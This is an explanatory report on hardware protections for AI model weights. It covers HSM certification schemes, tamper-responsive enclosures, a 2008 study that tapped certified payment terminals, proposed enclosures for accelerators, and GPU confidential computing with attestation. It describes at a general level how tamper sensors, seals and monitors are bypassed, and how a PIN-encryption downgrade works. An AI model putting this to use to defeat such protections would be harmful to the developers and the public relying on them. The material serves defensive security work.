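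Two approved HSMs can therefore differ greatly in how well they would resist a thief who could work on them undisturbed in a workshop. An AI developer that used a restricted HSM to guard the keys to its stored weights would also need to keep the room housing it up to standard. Even then, the exclusions could be too generous if the attacker were an employee allowed into the room or a state that could send armed men into it.

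ISO applies the same idea to the smart cards that staff use to manage HSMs. These cards are too small for the usual tamper-responsive protection. The standard allows them only if breaking into one card would not expose secrets held elsewhere, and only with extra controls to make unauthorised access noticeable.

ISO 13491 does not cover attacks that only disable a device, so a device could meet the standard and still be easy to sabotage.

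Version 5.0 of the HSM requirements, published in May 2026, requires laboratories to examine software more closely. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's announcement, they must now review source code for certain requirements and document their testing methods and sources of vulnerability information in more detail. Keys that protect the device itself must have an effective strength of at least 128 bits. The announcement doesn't mention any changes to the minimum attack scores.

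### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The US government's standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, uses four levels instead of a points score. The levels say which protections a module must have:

- **Level 1** requires no tamper protection, so software can qualify.
- **Level 2** adds evidence of tampering, such as seals.
- **Level 3** requires a module to erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door.
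- **Level 4** requires it to detect penetration from any direction and to protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

A product can have a valid certificate and no physical protection. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, with a level 1 certificate valid until November 2031 and "N/A" for physical security. A developer that wants protection against someone opening a server would have to check the certificate's level, not just look for the words "FIPS validated".

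Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, moved to "Historical" status on September 21, 2026 (Ivezic, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, 2026). Federal agencies should not include these modules in new purchases, according to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026). Buyers now need to look for a FIPS 140-3 certificate, although the change did not make the older modules easier to break into.

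Getting a certificate can take a long time. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Version 3.5 came out in April 2025, and the certificate for its FIPS component followed about 19 months later. By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records in Hurst's collection covered either of two new methods meant to resist quantum computers. AI developers that replace their hardware frequently could already be planning to buy something newer by the time a certificate arrives.

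Certificates also apply only to particular versions and settings. One unnamed sales engineer at an HSM manufacturer, quoted by the technology blog 808bits, estimated that over 90 percent of customers for FIPS-enabled HSMs switch FIPS mode off. PCI approval has a similar limit, because an HSM stops complying as soon as its owner installs unapproved software. It can regain its status if the owner reinstalls an approved version and can show who controlled the device in the meantime.

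### How much judgement goes into a score

A total such as 26 is less precise than it looks because it depends on several judgements. ENISA says evaluators often estimate the exploitation score instead of carrying out the full attack on a second device. The manufacturer, which usually pays the laboratory, can challenge the ratings before certification. If the two can't agree, the certification body decides.

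Disagreement over how to classify equipment can change whether a device passes. ENISA admits there is no clear line between standard and specialised equipment. If an attack needs the same equipment in both phases, classifying it as specialised rather than standard adds two points to each. A device that would have scored 23 then scores 27, which is enough to meet the PCI minimum total for a keypad, although the attack is no harder.

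For very simple attacks, such as tapping an ordinary cable between two devices, the PCI Security Standards Council tells laboratories to count only time and expertise, because counting all the usual factors would exaggerate the difficulty. Other requirements have no minimum score. For example, a terminal's power use and radio emissions must not reveal its keys in any "feasible" way, and the laboratory decides what is feasible.

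The council acknowledges these limits. In its HSM requirements, it calls the evaluation of physical security "very much a value judgment". Both standards are meant only to reduce fraud, and in them the council weighs the benefits of protection against the cost of designing and making the device. That is reasonable when a bank can absorb some fraud. A developer that can't tolerate a single theft would need to set different minimum scores and consider attacks that the laboratory didn't think of.

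### Could AI make certified devices easier to attack?

Finding an attack takes some reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to work out how it functions. AI has recently made one kind of reverse engineering much faster. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that a hobbyist site, decomp.dev, was closing because AI had undermined the community side of its work. Its users rebuilt the source code of commercial games, which used to take teams of volunteers years.

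Applying this to payment devices is an inference. ENISA warns that attackers' computers are becoming more powerful and their tools cheaper, but it does not mention AI. It also notes that people with little expertise can use tools others have developed and shared.

If AI could help with the keypad attack in the earlier example, it would mainly reduce the identification score. Suppose one expert could now find the attack within a week using only public information. Time would fall from five points to two, expertise from five to two, and knowledge from two to zero. The identification score would drop from 18 to 10, and the total from 27 to 19.

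The exploitation score might not change, because an attacker would still need a working terminal, the right equipment and a day alone with the device. Defences that make each repeat of the attack difficult may therefore hold up better against AI than defences that rely on keeping the design secret.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect on payment hardware than on games. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) points out that an AI agent can automatically check its rebuilt game against the original. A physical attack is harder to test, because a mistake may erase the terminal's keys, and the attacker would then need another sample. The attacker may also have to extract the terminal's software before an AI system can study it, whereas anyone can buy a copy of a game.

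States would probably gain less from this than criminals would, because states can already hire the experts. For AI developers, the greater change might be that more groups could attempt attacks that once needed a state's resources.

The score on a certificate doesn't fall automatically when attacks get easier. The council reviews its minimum scores periodically, and under version 6 its approval of a terminal's software expires after three years. If a laboratory decided in 2024 that an attack would take over a month to find, the approval could last until 2027, even if AI had cut the work to a few days.

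## Enclosures that detect opening and erase keys

A device that erases its keys during a break-in needs a sensor, a circuit that monitors the sensor even when the power is off, and a way to clear the memory before the intruder can read it. Payment terminals contain cheap versions of these parts. The IBM 4758, the server card that followed IBM's steel-cabinet HSM, has much more thorough versions, which its designers described in unusual detail.

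### Switches and meshes in payment terminals

The simplest sensor is a switch that the closed case holds down. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two terminals common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Opening the Ingenico's case released a switch and broke a circuit. Removing the keypad panel released four more contacts. A ring connected to the battery surrounded the contacts, presumably so that an attacker couldn't keep the circuit closed with a conductive liquid.

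A switch doesn't detect drilling, so manufacturers use a mesh, a thin conductor that winds back and forth so densely that a hole would probably cut it. One whole layer of the Ingenico's circuit board was a mesh, and a coarser mesh surrounded its processing module. The Dione had nothing to detect drilling from behind, but its manufacturer had potted the processor and keypad together, setting them in a solid compound that is hard to cut or dissolve.

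Drimer and colleagues found that both terminals protected their cryptographic keys fairly well, but the researchers still captured PINs and card details from a connection that the sensors didn't cover.

### The layers of the IBM 4758

The IBM 4758, which went on sale in August 1997, contained a complete small computer. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, by Smith, Perez and colleagues, reports that it earned the first level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of today's US standard.

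Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, describe how IBM added the protection from the inside out:

1. IBM wrapped the electronics in several layers of flexible sensing grid, like a present. Power and data passed through a thin, flat cable between the folds, because an ordinary connector would have left a hole.
2. It then potted the whole package. The conductors in the grids were not metal, and they closely resembled the potting compound, so an attacker would struggle to find them or to remove the compound without damaging them.
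3. A grounded metal shield went around the outside to reduce interference and radio emissions.

A monitoring circuit checked the grids for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity. An attacker who got past one layer had to start again at the next, while the outer layer could still set off the alarm.

An attacker might also try to make the card malfunction by overheating it or changing its power supply. The card's response depended on how far a reading was from normal, as Weingart (1999), in *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor*, sets out:

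| Reading | Milder problem | Serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | Too low to operate: the processor stops until it recovers | Above the safe limit: the card erases its keys |
| Battery | Low: the card gives a warning | Failed: the card erases its keys |
| High temperature | Above the operating limit: the processor stops | Above the storage limit: the card erases its keys |
| Low temperature | | Below a preset level: the card erases its keys |
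| Ionising radiation | | Significant amounts: the card erases its keys |

The milder responses matter because the voltage drops every time someone switches the server off. If the card responded to this drop as it does to an attack, it would erase its keys at every shutdown.

The card kept its secrets in memory that needs constant power. When the server was off, a small battery supplied both the memory and the tamper sensors. During an alarm, the circuit connected the memory's power supply to ground, which drained it almost at once. It also isolated the memory's data and control lines so that no current could leak in through them and preserve the contents.

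This used no software, because overwriting the keys would have required a working processor, which an attacker might already have disabled. Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues (2001), in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, say that a software response would have been too slow and unreliable.

The design team reported in 1998 that it had not managed to break its own protection. Researchers later extracted keys through the card's ordinary commands, without opening it.

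### Why erased memory can still hold data

Memory may keep its contents for a while after losing power, an effect called data remanence. Drimer and colleagues distinguish passive zeroization, which only cuts the power, from active zeroization, which overwrites the data. After passive zeroization, extreme temperatures or voltages can preserve data for seconds or even minutes.

The IBM 4758's type of memory could keep data at low temperatures even with the power connection grounded. The low-temperature sensor therefore erased the keys before the card became too cold for erasure to work. The radiation sensor had a similar purpose, since radiation can also make memory retain its contents.

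A memory cell that holds the same value for a long time can also become physically imprinted with it, and the value may remain detectable after erasure. The card's software periodically flipped every stored bit so that no cell held one value for long.

None of these measures worked for flash memory, which keeps data without power and needs power to be erased. Dyer and colleagues point out that no tamper-responsive device is guaranteed to have enough power left to erase it. They assumed that an attacker willing to destroy the card could read everything in flash. The card therefore encrypted sensitive data before storing it there and kept the encryption key in the battery-backed memory, where an alarm would erase it.

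### The cost of a false alarm

A more sensitive sensor detects smaller intrusions, but it also reacts to more harmless changes. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can’t Touch This*, give the example of a mesh 100 millimetres square. If an attacker electrically bypasses a patch 5 millimetres square, the resistance of the mesh changes by about

(5 × 5) ÷ (100 × 100) = 0.25%

The resistance of copper changes by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so warming a copper mesh by less than one degree would change its resistance by 0.25%. A monitor that erased keys at every change of that size would have to distinguish the attack from temperature changes caused by the weather, the cooling fans and the device's own workload.

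A device must erase its keys as soon as an alarm triggers, because an attacker may have them by the time the alarm is confirmed. Smith and Weingart accepted that cold storage or a botched battery change would erase an IBM 4758 that nobody had attacked. IBM initialised each card at the factory, so the card had to stay within the safe temperature range throughout delivery and storage.

After a false alarm erases a card, its owner can't reliably tell whether someone opened it. Smith and Weingart call this problem "basically unsolvable". Only the secrets in the protected memory could prove that the card was genuine, and the alarm erased them. An attacker could modify a card, reassemble it and return it, claiming that a false alarm had erased it.

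IBM designed a procedure to revive erased cards and permanently mark them as revived. The product's support team decided not to offer it, and IBM (1998) confirmed in the card's security policy that it did not revive production cards.

Banks can accept this because they can reload the keys into another HSM. Reviving an HSM is risky and repairing one is impossible, because a technician can't open the package without destroying the protection.

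### Seals and inspections

A seal erases nothing, so it avoids false alarms, but someone has to inspect it and recognise signs of tampering. Drimer and colleagues say adhesive seals that an attacker can't easily bypass are difficult to make, even with glues that react to peeling, solvents and extreme temperatures. They add that seals have very little value if the device's users don't know what to look for.

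Smith and Weingart had the same doubts about more expensive devices. They feared an attacker could open a card, change it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The person who unpacks a new card usually isn't a trained analyst and might be the attacker.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a more demanding kind of seal for nuclear inspections. It gives each seal random features that are hard to copy, such as scratches in metal or blobs of solder, and records them before use. After use, a laboratory compares the seal with the record. This makes it much harder to substitute a fake, but inspectors learn of tampering long after it happens.

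Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. They still think seals and cameras could help verify an AI treaty, because a cheating country would have to tamper with a large share of a datacenter's accelerators without leaving a trace. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to defeat only one seal.

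Strong walls alone aren't enough either. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1973 lecture on US communications security in which David Boak said that an expert using brute force could open even the best safes within a few minutes. An enclosure that erases its secrets can be much weaker than a safe, provided it reacts before the attacker reaches them.

### Better sensors and spinning meshes

Götte and Scheuermann (2026), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, built a monitor that sends a sharp electrical pulse into a mesh and times the echoes, rather than only measuring its resistance. Together, the echoes form a fingerprint of that particular mesh. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains that damage adds an echo.

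The prototype can distinguish times less than 200 trillionths of a second apart, 25 times better than earlier work. It detected every attack in the tests, which included touching the mesh with a measuring probe and soldering tiny connections to it. Its parts cost less than €10. It works with ordinary circuit boards instead of specially made foils, which could make large enclosures cheaper. Before using it on a server, an operator would need to know how often it raises false alarms over years of heating and cooling.

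Another research design needs no battery. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes an envelope that contains a mesh of electrodes. Small manufacturing differences give every envelope a unique pattern of capacitance, a measure of how much charge the electrodes hold. Engineers call this kind of unique pattern a physically unclonable function (PUF). When the device starts, it measures the pattern and uses it to compute a key that decrypts the device's other keys. A hole in the envelope changes the pattern, so the device can no longer compute that key.

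The envelope therefore protects the device while it is switched off, when there is no key in memory to steal. But it must produce exactly the same key in hot and cold conditions, and a wrong key after even slight tampering. A design that tolerates more environmental change may also still produce the correct key when the envelope has a small hole in it.

Petrie and Aarne add that computing the key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in closer to milliseconds. A running device would still need active sensors. An earlier envelope of this kind also limited the size of the board and the height of the components it could cover, and its monitoring electronics were expensive.

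The strangest design is Götte and Scheuermann's "inertial HSM", in which a simple mesh spins around a stationary computer. An attacker would have to work on the mesh while it moves or stop it first. A sensor on the mesh detects any slowing by measuring the outward acceleration *a*, which depends on the speed of rotation *ω* and the distance *r* from the axis:

*a* = *ω*²*r*

At 1,000 revolutions per minute, a sensor 10 centimetres from the axis experiences about 110 times the force of gravity. Halving the speed cuts this to a quarter, which even a cheap sensor can detect. Ordinary vibration is far weaker. Even the strongest shaking recorded in Japan's 2011 earthquake was about 3 times the force of gravity. A person spinning along with the mesh on a very fast swivel chair would, by the paper's calculation, experience about five times the acceleration a human can tolerate for more than a moment.

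The researchers' prototype exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute when clamped to a workbench, and its power supply and communications kept working. After calibration, the acceleration readings closely matched the formula, although errors reached 8% at 95 revolutions per minute. The prototype had room for only one or two Raspberry Pis, which are credit-card-sized computers. Its shaft was a weak point because the mesh moves slowly there and has to leave an opening. The experiments showed that the machine could spin and detect braking, but the researchers only estimated that a robot couldn't attack the moving mesh.

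### Heat, cables and repairs in an AI server

The spinning mesh has gaps that let air through, which addresses one of the biggest problems with putting a powerful computer in a sealed package. Götte and Scheuermann estimated how much heat could escape through a potted mesh 5 centimetres square and 5 millimetres thick. Each watt would raise the temperature difference across it by about 2 degrees, compared with 0.1 degrees for a good processor cooler. With 60 degrees to spare, the limits are

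potted mesh: 60 ÷ 2 = 30 watts

processor cooler: 60 ÷ 0.1 = 600 watts

This helps explain why HSMs are slow. When the researchers compared a top-of-the-range HSM made by Thales with a laptop, the HSM made about 20,000 digital signatures per second, slightly more than half as many as a single core of the laptop's processor.

An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Pushing that much heat through the same potted patch would take a temperature difference of 2,400 degrees, so nobody can protect an accelerator by wrapping it the way IBM wrapped the 4758.

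Petrie and Aarne discuss several alternatives. A very thin protective layer that conducts heat well could sit between the chip and its cooler. A larger enclosure could contain the cooler too, with air entering through metal foam that blocks any straight path to the inside. In a liquid-cooled server, coolant could circulate entirely within the enclosure and pass its heat to a separate liquid at the wall.

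The enclosure must also let cables in. The IBM 4758 had one flat cable, while a server needs thick power lines and many fast network connections. Larger enclosures could be filled with radio waves and monitored for changes in how the waves reflect. Götte and Scheuermann describe an earlier prototype that did this with ordinary WiFi parts. It could cheaply protect a larger volume than a fine mesh, but with less predictable security. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype's detection tests had used only metal probes.

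The enclosure could surround anything from a single chip to an entire datacenter. Larger enclosures need less redesign for each type of accelerator, but they also contain more parts that can fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each accelerator has a 1% chance of needing repair in any month. The chance that an enclosure with *n* accelerators needs opening is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Enclosure | Accelerators | Chance of a repair each month | Effect on security |
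|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1% | Tampering with its circuits would probably take advanced tools, but data leaving the chip needs encryption |
| One server tray | 4 | 4% | Links between the accelerators inside are protected |
| One rack | 72 | 52% | One successful break-in exposes 72 accelerators |
| Eight racks | 576 | 99.7% | Technicians would have to open it almost every month |

An operator could install spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place, as solid-state drives do with worn-out memory. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layouts, where one failure disrupts the routes between other chips.

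The inertial HSM's mesh isn't potted, so a technician can stop the mesh and replace a part. The owner would issue a digital permit for a particular machine and time, and the machine would prove its identity afterwards. But the owner has to trust the technician while the protection is off, or send witnesses.

### What erasing a key does for model weights

Erasing a key would make encrypted copies of the weights in storage unreadable, as it did for the data in the IBM 4758's flash memory. Weights in an accelerator's memory are a separate problem, since the accelerator has already decrypted them. The IBM 4758 erased its working memory as well as its keys, but it had only 4 megabytes. An Nvidia H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes and can move about 3 terabytes per second to and from its memory, so overwriting all of it would take at least

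80 gigabytes ÷ 3,000 gigabytes per second ≈ 27 milliseconds

That is fast enough to beat a person with a drill, and all the accelerators could do it at once. But it only works while the chip has power and runs properly, which IBM's designers refused to assume. Cutting the power doesn't depend on the chip working, but whoever designs the enclosure would have to measure how long the chip's memory keeps data afterwards. If the accelerator encrypted its memory, it could erase the encryption key instead, and only the weights in the computing circuits would remain readable.

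*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests erasing a different key, the one a GPU needs to start up. This would stop someone from using a stolen or modified GPU, but it wouldn't by itself clear weights already in memory. The paper also warns that if the protection stops working when the power is off, an attacker could tamper with the hardware then. The IBM 4758 avoided this by running its sensors on a battery.

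If the weights are intact elsewhere, reloading them after a false alarm might take minutes, as it did for the trillion-weight model in LMSYS's tests. Deciding whether to trust the server again is harder. IBM's answer was to stop using the card, but few operators would scrap a rack of accelerators because a sensor overheated. A rack costs about $4 million, according to an estimate in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

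An operator with guards and cameras has better evidence than IBM had, because it may be able to show that nobody came near the rack. It could therefore let sensors erase keys fairly readily, then use the camera footage to decide whether to return the server to service. That decision would be only as reliable as the guards and cameras.

### Enclosures proposed for AI hardware

Petrie and Aarne designed FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) for developers that want to prove how they use their accelerators. A monitoring processor would check each accelerator's work, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. If inspectors were checking past use, the enclosure would need only to show evidence of tampering. To enforce limits on future use, it would have to disable the accelerator before an attacker could remove the monitoring processor.

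An enclosure that detects opening could also destroy the chip in several ways. Capacitors could send a damaging surge of voltage through it. Thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches could permanently disable it, but chipmakers would have to build these into the design. A more experimental idea is to burn the chip with a thin layer of reactive material. All of these destroy an expensive accelerator, so false alarms would have to be much rarer than with a system that only erases keys.

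To stop theft of confidential data, Petrie and Aarne recommend erasing all the data and keys when the enclosure detects tampering, and making sure the owner knows about it. Each accelerator could regularly signal that it is secure, and the owner would investigate if the signal stopped. They also suggest spreading sensors around the enclosure so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one part.

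These are design options, not results from a working enclosure. The closest existing products are for cryptography. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the manufacturers had published little about how the protection works. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

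MIRI's proposal is much cheaper because it has a narrower purpose. MIRI imagines a treaty under which inspectors monitor all the official network connections of another country's datacenter. The country might try to bypass the monitors by sending data through radio, sound or power cables. To prevent this, the inspectors would put sheet metal around each group of eight racks and add filters, jammers and sensors. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks.

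This enclosure has doors for maintenance and doesn't erase anything. But a plate of tempered glass under each rack works like a seal, because it would shatter if someone drilled through it from below.

The design aims to limit secret transmissions to a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 50 years. A thief who opened the doors and reached the servers could copy the weights much faster, so the limit works only while guards and inspectors keep people out. MIRI also assumes that the country would lose by being caught even once, but a state that steals weights might not care if the developer finds out later.

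MIRI based its estimates on three weeks of research and recommends that treaty members build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

### What the SL5 draft requires

Control SR-9 in the SL5 draft requires tamper protection for accelerators in a Weight Enclave. Thiergart and colleagues extend this requirement to every place where confidential data exists unencrypted, including the accelerator's computing circuits, its memory, and the small security component that stores its keys. An HSM that protected only the key to the stored weights would therefore not be enough.

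SR-9 lets organisations choose how to provide this protection according to the threats they face, and the response to tampering "may include zeroization". One company could put a mesh around each chip, and another could put sensors around a rack. The draft sets no response time, minimum attack score or acceptable rate of false alarms, so a laboratory would have no agreed way to test whether an enclosure met the requirement.

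Leaving the choice open is understandable in a first draft, since the best option depends on how the accelerator encrypts its data. The draft calls for weights to arrive encrypted and stay that way until they are inside the accelerator. If chipmakers achieved this, the enclosure could be as small as the accelerator, and technicians could replace fans, cables and power supplies without opening it. If the weights also passed unencrypted through other parts of the server, the enclosure would have to cover those parts too.

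Under a related control, chipmakers would build in tamper protection during design and manufacturing. This could take too long for the SL5 task force, which wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work. A developer equipping a single Weight Enclave wouldn't have to wait for older chips to become obsolete, but a four-year design process that began at the end of 2026 would still miss the target.

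## Data that leaves the protected boundary

A sensor mesh protects only what is behind it, but a PIN has to travel from the keypad to the device that checks it, and model weights have to travel from storage to the accelerators that use them. In the two British terminals that Drimer and colleagues studied in 2008, the PIN was exposed on its way to the card.

### Two certified terminals for less than $20 each

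The researchers bought two Ingenico i3300s and two Dione Xtremes online for under $20 each. They took one of each model apart and attacked the other. Both models had passed Visa's security evaluation.

The terminals' sensors mostly worked as intended, but the line to the customer's chip card was unencrypted and exposed, so an attacker who connected a wire to it could record the PIN and card details.

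The card details included a full copy of the magnetic strip's data, which banks stored on the chip for compatibility with older systems. A thief could write this copy onto a blank card and use the card with the recorded PIN. The fake had no chip, but it worked in cash machines abroad and in some British ones that still accepted the strip.

With some practice, attaching the tap took minutes. Drimer and colleagues estimated that recording and analysing the payments required a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment and some experience in digital design. Each payment took up about a kilobyte, so a megabyte of memory could hold about a thousand. The terminal was unlikely to detect the tap, because a well-made one barely changes the signal.

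In February 2008, the researchers repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the owner's permission. They captured a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the terminal's alarm.

Visa's evaluation required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions:

- Defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal.
- The terminal would detect a PIN-stealing bug.
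- Inserting a bug would take more than ten hours.
- Inserting a bug would cost more than $25,000.

Neither terminal met any of them. For $25,000, an attacker could have bought more than 1,250 of the terminals.

The researchers had sent their findings to the terminal manufacturers, to Visa, and to APACS, the British banks' trade association, in November 2007. APACS refused to withdraw the terminals, saying that tampering was harder than the researchers suggested, that criminals had simpler methods, and that banks had quickly detected the few cases so far. But even a few incidents could be very expensive. The researchers knew of two criminal cases in which defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums.

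### How sound parts made an unsafe system

The attack worked because the manufacturers left the card line exposed, and because the banks issued cards that couldn't decrypt an encrypted PIN, put an exact copy of the magnetic strip on the chip, and kept accepting cards without chips. Changing any one of these decisions would have stopped the attack or made it less profitable.

The cheaper cards saved the banks perhaps $1 each on 70 million accounts, or about $70 million. Counterfeit cards caused £72.3 million of fraud in the first half of 2007 alone, roughly twice those savings at the exchange rate of the time. But that figure covers all counterfeiting, and the study doesn't estimate how much involved tampered terminals.

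An industry insider who had worked on a closely related product told the researchers that its modules met or exceeded best practice. But each module's designers had no guidance on how it fitted into the security of the whole system. An engineer could build a mesh that reliably detected drilling without knowing that a readable PIN would pass along a line outside it. The people who chose the cards could assume that the terminal would protect that line.

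The documentation for chip payments ran to 3,662 pages, with 726 pages of core specifications, 2,126 of testing documents, and 810 of additional requirements from Visa. Individual banks recorded further decisions in confidential papers. None of these documents explained to designers in one place which parts relied on which.

### A few pages that every engineer would read

Drimer and colleagues proposed a security architecture document, a short statement of the threats a system faces and how it deals with them. It should be public if the public has to rely on the system, and only a few pages long, because engineers who also have to worry about cost and reliability can't follow a complicated set of security rules. For each protected boundary, it would state:

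1. what attackers can do in the surroundings, and what protection any outer layers provide
2. which data crosses the boundary, and what protection that data needs
3. what the boundary guarantees to whatever is inside it
4. what protection it gives to any smaller protected containers within it.

The document would also list every relevant combination of options that banks could choose. A long list would be a reason to offer fewer options.

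The researchers tried the method on the British system by following each piece of data across the boundaries:

| Data | Where it goes | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| PIN | From the customer to the terminal, then to the card | Readable on the line to the card |
| Card details | From the card to the terminal, then to the bank | Readable on the line to the card, and sometimes on the line to the bank |
| Price | From the terminal's screen to the customer | A dishonest terminal can show a false price |

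The last gap allows a relay attack, in which a fake terminal passes messages between a real card and a real terminal somewhere else. A customer who thinks she is paying £2 for parking could be buying $20,000 of casino chips in Macao. The thief doesn't need to read any secret, because every message is genuine.

An architecture document would have helped the engineer who designed the mesh. It might not have changed the banks' decision, since they knew their cards didn't encrypt the PIN. The researchers thought the main cause was that the banks didn't give enough priority to protecting cardholders.

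### Encrypting the PIN and making the copy useless

More expensive cards let the terminal encrypt the PIN so that only the card can decrypt it. Someone tapping the line would still get the card details, but not the PIN.

This protection had a weakness too. Each card gives the terminal a list of the ways it can check a PIN. On eight of the 15 cards the researchers examined, the bank hadn't signed this list, so an attacker who could alter messages could change it to show that the card didn't support encryption. The terminal would then send the PIN unencrypted. The specifications the researchers read seemed to cover only attackers who listen to messages without altering them.

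The other fix was to make the copied card details useless. The magnetic strip contains a security code, and in 2002 Visa proposed putting a different code, called the iCVV, in the chip's copy of the strip data. A fake strip made from the chip's data would then carry the wrong code, and any bank that checked it could refuse the payment. APACS said all British cards issued since January 2008 had an iCVV, but in February the researchers found banks still issuing cards whose chips held an exact copy of the strip data.

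Drimer and colleagues preferred these changes to better shielding because they doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could protect the card line. They expected a thin device hidden in the card slot to bypass all the sensors, although they hadn't built one.

Encryption can protect weights in transit in the same way, but weights have no equivalent of the iCVV, because a stolen model runs without anyone's approval.

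### How a server gets the key to the weights

A developer that encrypts its stored weights has to get the decryption key to the right server without giving it to the people who run that server.

Confidential computing does this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. On a server, the TEE usually contains a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never has, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

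The developer still needs to know that the TEE is real and is running the right software, which is the purpose of attestation. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describe similar procedures:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key management service. The encrypted weights can then go into ordinary cloud storage.
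2. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the software by computing a short digital fingerprint of it. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The virtual machine asks for the key. It sends signed statements from the processor and the GPU that identify the chips and include the fingerprints. It also sends a temporary public key, whose private counterpart stays inside the TEE.
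4. A verification service checks that the signatures come from genuine chips and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The operator's network can carry the message, but only the TEE can read it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, then encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU.

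The GPU signs its statement with a private key built into the chip at the factory, which software can't read. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* adds that attestation normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay each answer from the model.

The key service has to release its key to a TEE, whereas an HSM can check a PIN without releasing its key. Once the TEE has the key, the security of the weights depends on that TEE.

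Attestation shows that the approved software is running, but that software could still have a flaw that leaks the weights. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against such flaws, or against an operator who refuses to run the model.

The key service is another potential weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who took over a developer's cloud administrator account could change the rules on who may use the key, and then decrypt the weights without attacking a chip. For its top two security levels, RAND requires the TEE to generate the key and keep it inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model.

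### What current accelerators encrypt

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and extended it with Blackwell. Both need a processor that has a TEE of its own. This is how they treat the weights at each point:

| Where the weights are | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Server's main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
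| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted across up to eight GPUs |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, with access controls | Disputed, but probably the same as Hopper |
| Computing circuits | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways to protect data moving between the processor and the GPU. In the simpler one, the processor puts encrypted data in a shared area of memory, called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies and decrypts it. The other encrypts the link itself, which avoids the extra copying but requires support from the processor, the GPU and any switch between them.

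On Hopper, NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between GPUs in its eight-GPU mode to improve performance. NVIDIA restored it on Blackwell. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them.

The sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, a Blackwell chip, does, but could not test this because no cloud company yet offered the chip with confidential computing. *CloakLM* (2026) states that weights sit unencrypted in the memory of both generations and that the GPU only controls which programs may read them. The reason it gives, that the GPU reads the weights constantly and encryption would slow every access, is plausible.

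*CloakLM* is the more recent and more specific source, so a developer should assume that the weights are readable there. NVIDIA could settle the question by publishing more. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the H100, says that the company's lack of transparency makes its system's security hard to evaluate.

GPU memory would be harder for an intruder to reach than a server's main memory, because it sits inside the same package as the GPU chip, while main memory usually comes in removable modules.

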